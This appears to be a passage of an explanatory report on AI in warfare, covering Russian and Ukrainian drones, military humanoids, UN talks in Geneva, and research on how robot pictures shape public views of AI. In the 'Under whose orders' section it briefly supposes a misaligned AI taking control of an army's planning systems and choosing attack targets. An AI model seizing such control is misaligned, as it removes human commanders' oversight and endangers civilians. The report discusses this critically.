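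Most accounts of Ukraine's own forces describe systems that are not yet fully autonomous. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the present stage "task-level autonomy". The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

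### Drones with no operator to lose

Russia has probably crossed that line. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists who examined a Russian V2U drone found a computer powerful enough to run software that recognises objects and makes decisions, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. In combat, V2Us have chosen their own targets and flown in groups, apparently recognising one another by painted markings. CSIS adds that Russia has kept using them despite the resulting civilian casualties.

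*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes one such attack. Ukrainian investigators found a small NVIDIA computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, but no radio. Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising attacks like this, but the missing radio is physical evidence that is hard to explain away.

The arrangements in use therefore differ a great deal in what they leave to a person:

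| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Can a person call it off at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | The operator | The operator | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Short-range drone with terminal guidance | The operator, sometimes at the software's suggestion | Software, if the link fails | Not once the link has failed |
| Ukrainian long-range drone with AI | People choose the area, and software picks the target in it | Software | Only if a link survives the jamming |
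| Russian V2U | Software | Software | No |

The case in the last row is still uncommon. In a few places, armies have used drones that can strike independently, but these drones are not yet widely used, according to activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports a United Nations finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. The figure is strong evidence that drones kill many people, but it is very weak evidence about AI because it doesn't separate drones guided by software from those a person flew all the way. NPR says humans remain in control "for now", though very remotely.

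### Robots on the ground

Ukraine has also captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that such systems completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026. But unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous, The Decoder cautions. In a similar operation north of Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered every ground robot by remote control.

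An assault without soldiers looks much more like a science-fiction war than a single drone does, but it may involve less AI. A drone flies the last few hundred metres through open air, while a ground robot has to cross mud, craters and wire, so its human driver is harder to replace with AI.

### Humanoids in military hands

Armies are interested in humanoids too, though so far mainly for trials and support work.

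Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, is the best-known maker of humanoids designed for war. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's $24 million Pentagon contract as one to develop humanoid robot soldiers. *这家机器人公司拟向俄乌战场部署人形机器人士兵* (2026), from the Chinese trade website RFID世界网, says less dramatically that the money pays for research into whether the robots could do inspections, move supplies and handle weapons for the US army, navy and air force.

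In 2026 Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine, where they did logistics and reconnaissance outside combat. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the robots' batteries ran down too soon, they had too little protection from water and dust, and they couldn't carry heavy loads. The trials also showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall.

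Foundation's new model, the MK2, addresses some of these problems. The company says the robot can carry 91 kilograms and learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations, and that its parts cost half as much. Foundation supports military use as long as a person makes the final decision to use force, but it hasn't ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that Phantoms could carry weapons from 2027.

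That date is uncertain. RFID世界网 reported in June that Foundation hoped to make thousands of robots in 2026, but the company ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late, according to InternetUA. Early production of the MK2 should begin in early 2027. It is also unclear whether the research contracts will lead to large orders.

The US Air Force plans to use a humanoid for a more ordinary job, inspecting aircraft. On 3 December 2026, Agility and Asylon Robotics announced a contract to bring Agility's Digit to a maintenance depot at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. South (2026) reports in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* that Digit will join Asylon's robot dogs and flying drones, which began visual inspections there early in the year. A full manual inspection of a C-5 transport plane can take four to six weeks, and an Asylon executive says robots and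 software can cut this to days or hours.

SunMedia's *美國空軍引進雙足人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same 18-month project, gives a much more modest target of cutting inspection time by up to 50%, so a six-week inspection would still take at least three weeks. The project also aims to have one operator supervise at least five robots. None of this involves weapons, although faster repairs would return military aircraft to service sooner.

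China's military humanoid looks the most like the robot image. People's Daily's *中国の人型ロボット兵士が初公開へ* (2026) announced its public debut at the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December. iNews24's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업* (2026) describes a training video of an adult-sized robot with a camouflage-coloured body, a helmet and body armour. The robot crouches, crawls and joins a mock battle alongside three four-legged "robot wolves".

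State television says there are prototypes for engineering work, reconnaissance, and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. It is unknown whether any combat unit will receive them, but Chinese planners are certainly considering combat uses. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026) reports that the army's newspaper drew conclusions from China's World Humanoid Robot Games two days after robots boxed and sprinted there in August. The same report in The Star, *From dance floor to war* (2026), describes military researchers' scenarios in which humanoids join an assault on a city or slip behind enemy lines.

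| Robot | Trials | Logistics or support work | Armed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Two robots in Ukraine | Carrying supplies and scouting during the trials | Possible from 2027 |
| Digit | Planned at Robins | Aircraft inspection, under contract | None planned |
| China's humanoid | Training at a weapons test site | Prototypes for engineers and hazard teams | Research scenarios only |

### Legs, wheels and rotors

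The usual argument for giving robots a human shape is that places and tools are made for people. The argument applies to war too, and Chinese state television uses it to explain the new robot. A humanoid could in principle climb a ladder out of a cellar, open a door, drive an old lorry and pick up a dead soldier's rifle.

A human shape is less of an advantage for a weapon than for a worker. An army that wants a robot to fire a gun can bolt the gun to a vehicle and connect the trigger to a motor, which is far easier than building a hand that can hold a rifle. It can also make the vehicle drive itself. Being able to open doors also matters less, because a drone can fly through a window and an explosive can remove the door. A robot needs to turn the door handle only if it must avoid harming the building and the people inside.

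Wheels, tracks and rotors have their own advantages. The first Phantom walks at about 6 kilometres an hour, so it takes about ten minutes to cover a kilometre, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds. The Phantom also uses power just to stay upright, while a tracked vehicle can switch off its motors and wait. A low vehicle is also harder to see and much harder to knock over.

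Carrying supplies is a fairer test, since Phantom did that job. Suppose any robot on a dangerous route lasts an average of ten trips before the enemy destroys it, and a small tracked vehicle can carry 200 kilograms. Both figures are invented, but Phantom's loads are as reported.

| Robot | Load per trip | Delivered before it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1 | 20 kg | 200 kg |
| Phantom MK2 | 91 kg | 910 kg |
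| Tracked vehicle | 200 kg | 2,000 kg |

Even at the same price, the tracked vehicle would deliver ten times as much as the first Phantom and about twice as much as the second. The newer model narrows the gap, but a humanoid would have to be cheaper or survive longer to be the better choice, and its extra joints make both unlikely. It makes sense on this route only if the last stretch is a staircase or a narrow trench.

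Another, more unusual argument for the human shape is that it could deceive an enemy in war. According to RFID世界网, Phantom gives off heat in a pattern similar to a person's, so an enemy looking through an infrared sight could mistake it for one. This would be useful for a decoy but a drawback for a robot carrying supplies, since the enemy would shoot at it as they would at a soldier.

A humanoid is better suited to the depot in Georgia than to the front. Human mechanics have always maintained the aircraft there, nobody is shooting, and a robot with a flat battery can wait for a charger. Even so, Asylon leaves much of the observation to flying and four-legged machines and, in its announcement with Agility, assigns Digit the "detailed, hands-on work". This division of labour is sensible, and it gives the humanoid the work least relevant to fears about armed robots.

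### Under whose orders

Strictly, these weapons don't support the pathway claim, because none of those in use has a human shape. They do support a broader version of it, since AI already helps to kill people through machines with rotors, wings or tracks.

In the films, though, the machines also fight for their own ends. A V2U chooses its target without human approval, but its makers decided what it should look for, its commanders decided where to send it, and it has no goals of its own. Its AI is also very different from the systems that worry researchers most, because it recognises objects in pictures and couldn't plan a campaign or deceive anyone.

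When an armed drone kills the wrong people, the mistake may lie as much in the order as in the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If a commander sends it to an area with 50 of each, it will on average pick out 47.5 military vehicles and 2.5 civilian ones, so 5% of its possible targets will be civilian. If the area has 5 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, it will on average pick out 4.75 of each, so half of its possible targets will be civilian. The software is equally accurate in both places, so the difference comes from the commander's decision about where to send the drone.

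Weapons like these could still make the film story more plausible later, though whoever took control of them would gain little from legs. A misaligned AI that gained control of an army's planning systems could send them to attack wherever it chose, and there would be fewer people along the way who might refuse. Because a V2U has no radio, nobody can hijack it in flight or call it back, but someone who altered its software before launch could choose its targets.

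### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate, including 66 members of the convention, just over half. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

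Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week at the November conference and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without saying whether it would be binding.

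Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that this was a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that commanders must remain responsible because "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." The delay matters because armies are not waiting for rules, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before US diplomats asked for five more years.

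The countries agree on more of the substance than this suggests. Their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, countries should, among other measures, limit where and how long such a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its mission without human involvement, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself.

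The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone whose operator has marked the target does not meet this definition, even if software steers the final approach. The V2U does meet it. Ukraine's long-range drones probably do too, because a weapon still counts under the draft if a person sets the parameters of its targets in advance.

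The definition does not depend on a machine's shape. A drone small enough to fit in a rucksack could meet it, but a humanoid with a rifle would not if a soldier chose each target by remote control.

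## What robot pictures teach their viewers

People who expect autonomous weapons to look like humanoids will watch for the wrong machines. Critics of the robot image think it encourages similar mistakes about AI in general. An accurate photograph of a robot can still mislead readers if the story beside it is about software. Researchers have good evidence on how often newspapers use such pictures, but much less on what people learn from them.

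### How often robots illustrate AI

In one of the few careful counts, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from 589 articles about AI in six national German newspapers and magazines. The articles were published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three trained coders recorded the objects in each picture and the kind of AI the article was about.

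| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| Share that were people | 44% | 45% |
| Share that were robots | 16% | 7% |
| Share that were computers | 9% | 13% |

People were by far the most common subject, usually because the newspaper was showing someone from the story. But the number of robots rose from about 35 to 67 because the papers published many more pictures of AI. Among only the objects meant to show AI itself, robots made up a larger share, roughly 43% in the first period and 30% in the second. Almost all the later robots (97%) were humanoid.

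Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found no striking mismatch between pictures and articles. Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, had a robot picture. But the researchers used a fairly generous standard. They considered robots largely suitable for articles about reinforcement learning because engineers use it to train robots, although companies also use it to train chatbots and game-playing programs.

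The result may not apply outside these six newspapers, all serious national titles. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues mention an automated study of news pictures from the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The German count also stops in October 2023, before humanoids went on sale in large numbers, so we can't tell from it whether real robots have brought the pictures back.

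Image generators have done worse than the German newspapers. AI Snake Oil gave Stable Diffusion four prompts about AI and made 20 pictures with each. Asking for AI "in healthcare" or "in science" hardly helped, since 19 of the 20 pictures still contained humanoids and only one had anything to do with the subject. Asking for "machine learning" instead got rid of the robots, but most of the pictures were unusable. By comparison, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock picture site Shutterstock contained humanoids or robots.

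This was a small test of an early generator, but the pattern has continued. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to illustrate recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens, according to the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*. AI Snake Oil warns of a cycle in which generators learn from clichéd stock pictures, newspapers publish the results, and later generators learn from those.

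### Why critics object

The best-known critic of robot pictures is Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration that offers alternatives. It objects that robot pictures imply robots where there are none, hide the people responsible for AI, and give a false idea of what AI can do. Its guide draws on a year of discussions with more than 100 experts.

Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Reuters Institute that putting a robot on a story about language models is like putting a pear on a story about apples. She added that a lone brain or a robot in a thinking pose may make AI seem cleverer than it is. The second objection is weaker now than when she made it, because she could then describe most AI as narrow, whereas some current models can carry out long hacking tasks with little help. But a picture of a humanoid deftly threading a needle would still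 exaggerate a lot, given how badly robot models do at inserting a charger.

The objection about responsibility has held up better, especially for weapons. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, describes pictures of humanoids holding guns, marching in troops and pressing nuclear buttons. She argues that a robot turning on its makers looks inevitable, which draws attention away from the people who chose to build and use the weapon. A drone's mistakes can depend as much on where its commander sends it as on its software, but a picture of an angry robot leaves the commander out.

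More realistic military pictures can mislead too. Nadibaidze notes that articles on autonomous weapons often show the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that is not an autonomous weapon. Many others show soldiers in headsets against a calming blue background. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, calls this style the "deep blue sublime". Nadibaidze would rather see pictures of the people who run these systems and of the soldiers and civilians the systems may affect. Her article explains what is wrong with the cliché, but it is weaker evidence of how common the cliché is, because it discusses examples instead of counting pictures.

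Even people who know that these pictures are misleading use them. Delegates arriving at a 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons saw a cut-out of a metallic robot, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham. Newspapers also have practical reasons for using them. Mustaklem says that stock libraries offer little else and that the journalist who wrote a story rarely chooses its picture. When she worked on AI articles for a healthcare client, none of the pictures from Better Images of AI were suitable.

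### What experiments have measured

Few experiments have tested what menacing robot pictures do to people's opinions. The most relevant is by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, who surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. At random, some then read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both, and some neither. The survey also showed each person one of the following, again at random:

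- an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri;
- two real, friendly-looking personal robots;
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film;
- no picture.

Participants then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

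The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered a little in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the Echo Dot and Siri with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film robots with the frightening text. That gap of 0.48 is much larger than the 0.18 difference between the hopeful and frightening texts averaged over all the picture groups, partly because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups.

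One more picture of the Terminator may not matter much to people who have already seen dozens. Bingaman and colleagues showed each picture once, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of years of exposure. They also measured people's support for AI, not what they thought AI was. Someone could become more convinced that AI means robots without changing their mind about whether the government should fund AI. The critics worry mainly about this kind of misunderstanding, which the experiment didn't test.

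Experiments with words give a similar impression. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists writing for Good Authority, asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference, nor did asking about science fiction films first. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the film questions came first. These people may differ from others in many ways besides the films they watch.

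Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the subtler effect of describing software in human terms. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without such wording. Among the 815 people in the final sample, human-like wording made little or no difference to views on matters such as losing control of AI. A separate group read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. This suggests that people respond less to hints, which are mostly what a stock picture of a robot offers, than to what an article tells them.

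A human-like appearance can also make people less afraid. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,256 people and a financial advice system, in which human-like design indirectly lowered the risk people perceived by increasing their trust. If this is also true of pictures, the smiling white robot could mislead viewers more than the one with red eyes.

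Surveys of what people think AI is also don't show whether they got the idea from pictures. *AI Snake Oil* cites a British survey in which 25% of respondents defined AI as robots, and partly attributes this to the media. But *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's own metaphors for AI, and only 8% of them compared it to a robot, slightly fewer than compared it to a brain. The questions were too different for the two figures to show a trend.

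### The dispute over the Terminator

Some people who worry about AI want to keep the comparison with the Terminator. The argument began on a podcast in March 2021, when the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper replied that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that science fiction had damaged work on the problem. In 2022, skluug responded that the honest answer was yes, apart from the time travel.

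skluug thinks advocates deny the resemblance because they don't want to sound silly. This may not work, since they then describe machines wiping out humanity, and listeners wonder what the difference was supposed to be. skluug also thinks films can win support for a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped asteroid research get political backing. But those films came out soon after people had seen a comet hit Jupiter, so it's hard to know how much credit they deserve.

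Yglesias sided with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thinks the relevant part of the story is Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, which happens offscreen. He also thinks the films are realistic about politics. The heroine tries to prevent the disaster by destroying one research project, but rival armies would continue the same work. But he isn't sure that public awareness of AI risk matters much.

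Critics reply that comparing AI to the Terminator puts off the people whose help is most useful. Engineers and officials have to decide quickly which ideas deserve their time, and may assume that anyone who mentions the Terminator got the worry from a film. Others object that the films are mostly about people beating robots, which teaches audiences that the danger is in the robots and that courage can defeat it. A defender can answer that a humanoid uprising is unlikely but easy to imagine, while a more careful comparison may leave no impression.

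Neither side tested how engineers, officials or anyone else reacts. Bingaman and colleagues found that the film robots alone didn't change opinions much in either direction, which suggests that both sides may be exaggerating, at least about pictures and the general public.

The defence also works better in conversation than in a newspaper. Yglesias recommends the comparison provided people explain that they mean Skynet and not the androids. A speaker can do that in a sentence, but a metal skull above a headline shows one of the androids, and many readers will never read far enough to find an explanation.

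### What a real robot's looks reveal

Real robots can now be used to test the appearance claim, which is that people can recognise dangerous AI by sight. The most alarming one on sale may be Unitree's GD01. Campbell reports that its designer, Wang Xingxing, had the idea after watching a martial arts fight and borrowed from a machine in the film *Avatar*. It weighs half a ton and walks on two legs or four, so it could be dangerous to stand near. But it has a human pilot, so we can learn very little about AI from its frightening looks.

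Home robots look much gentler. The company 1X covers its NEO in soft material and a knitted suit. A visitor can infer from the padding that the robot should hurt less if it bumps into someone, but not whether an AI or a remote operator is controlling it.

Another humanoid, Futurist, walked down Fifth Avenue in New York on 3 December 2026. It made a heart shape with its hands, danced a Charleston and stopped at a hot dog stand to look at the prices. Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* describes dozens of curious onlookers, a man in a suit shaking his head, and a passer-by who called the robot "Freaky" and said "It was staring me down". The $89,000 robot has digital eyes and no mouth. Its maker is marketing it first as help for parents, because its built-in ChatGPT can help children with homework.

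The passer-by was reacting to a pair of digital eyes. The same chatbot on a phone might have given a child the same answers, but it would not have seemed to stare at anyone. Research suggests that this reaction is common. PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes an experiment in which 200 adults viewed pictures of humanoids, some with the eyes digitally removed. The researchers found that eyes affected how much of a mind people saw in a robot.

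Faces also affect trust, but not always in the same direction. In *Human-robot interaction*, 37 people said they would trust a robot in a picture. When the researchers showed them a version with a face, 20 of them said they wouldn't trust it or weren't sure. But about half of those who had been unsure about the first robot trusted the second. The participants judged pictures without knowing anything about the software, so at least some of them must have been reacting to something irrelevant.

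Behaviour can be just as easy to misread. Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this as cowering, but the robot probably kneels for safety rather than out of fear, since a heavy machine on its knees has less far to fall and is less likely to land on anyone.

Much of the research on attitudes to humanoids measures whether people like having them around. Radka, Layne and Cakmak, for example, showed 76 people pictures of humanoids and more specialised robots helping in the home, and asked them to compare the two. But comfort is a poor guide to danger. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who watched videos suggesting that robots could be conscious felt more comfortable than other participants with robot staff in shops and restaurants, but considered robots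 about as great a threat to human safety.

A machine's body can sometimes reveal something about its software, as the V2U drone's missing radio did. But investigators were able to examine the wreckage, while people on the ground would have seen only a drone.

Avoiding robots that look frightening would be a bad way to avoid hijacked ones. Suppose a city has 1,000 humanoids, of which 100 look menacing, and hackers take over ten at random. Someone who avoids the menacing ones will on average avoid one hijacked robot and 99 harmless ones, and may still meet the other nine hijacked robots. If the hackers can choose, they will probably prefer friendly-looking robots, because people let those into their homes.

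### One picture, four stories

The same photograph of a humanoid can be a good or bad illustration depending on the story:

A photograph of Figure's robot placing metal parts at BMW accurately illustrates a story about that trial. It would be less suitable for a story about factory automation in general, because fixed industrial robots are far more common. The caption should also include whether the robot was working without a person controlling it, since a still photograph can't show that.

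A picture of a humanoid robot would be misleading in a story about a chatbot, even if the story mentioned a robot. In the Gavalas case, a picture of the robot he allegedly went to intercept would show what he is said to have believed, but the alleged harm came from a conversation. A photograph of Gavalas or an extract from the chat would be better. The exception is a story about a product like Futurist, which puts a chatbot in a robot.

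When hackers used AI agents to attack French websites, no robot was involved. A picture of a humanoid at a keyboard would show a machine that wasn't there and leave out the hackers who chose to launch the attack. Mustaklem suggests asking the article's writer for a more specific idea, which in this case might be one of the websites or the investigators who traced the attack.

A hijacked robot fleet is the hardest case, because the humanoid is the right machine to show. Campbell warns that a hacked humanoid could bring the dangers of online crime into homes and nurseries, and a picture of one would help readers understand that. But giving it red eyes would teach readers to look for a sign that a real hacked robot wouldn't have. An ordinary photograph of the affected model would be more accurate, and probably more frightening to anyone who owned that model.
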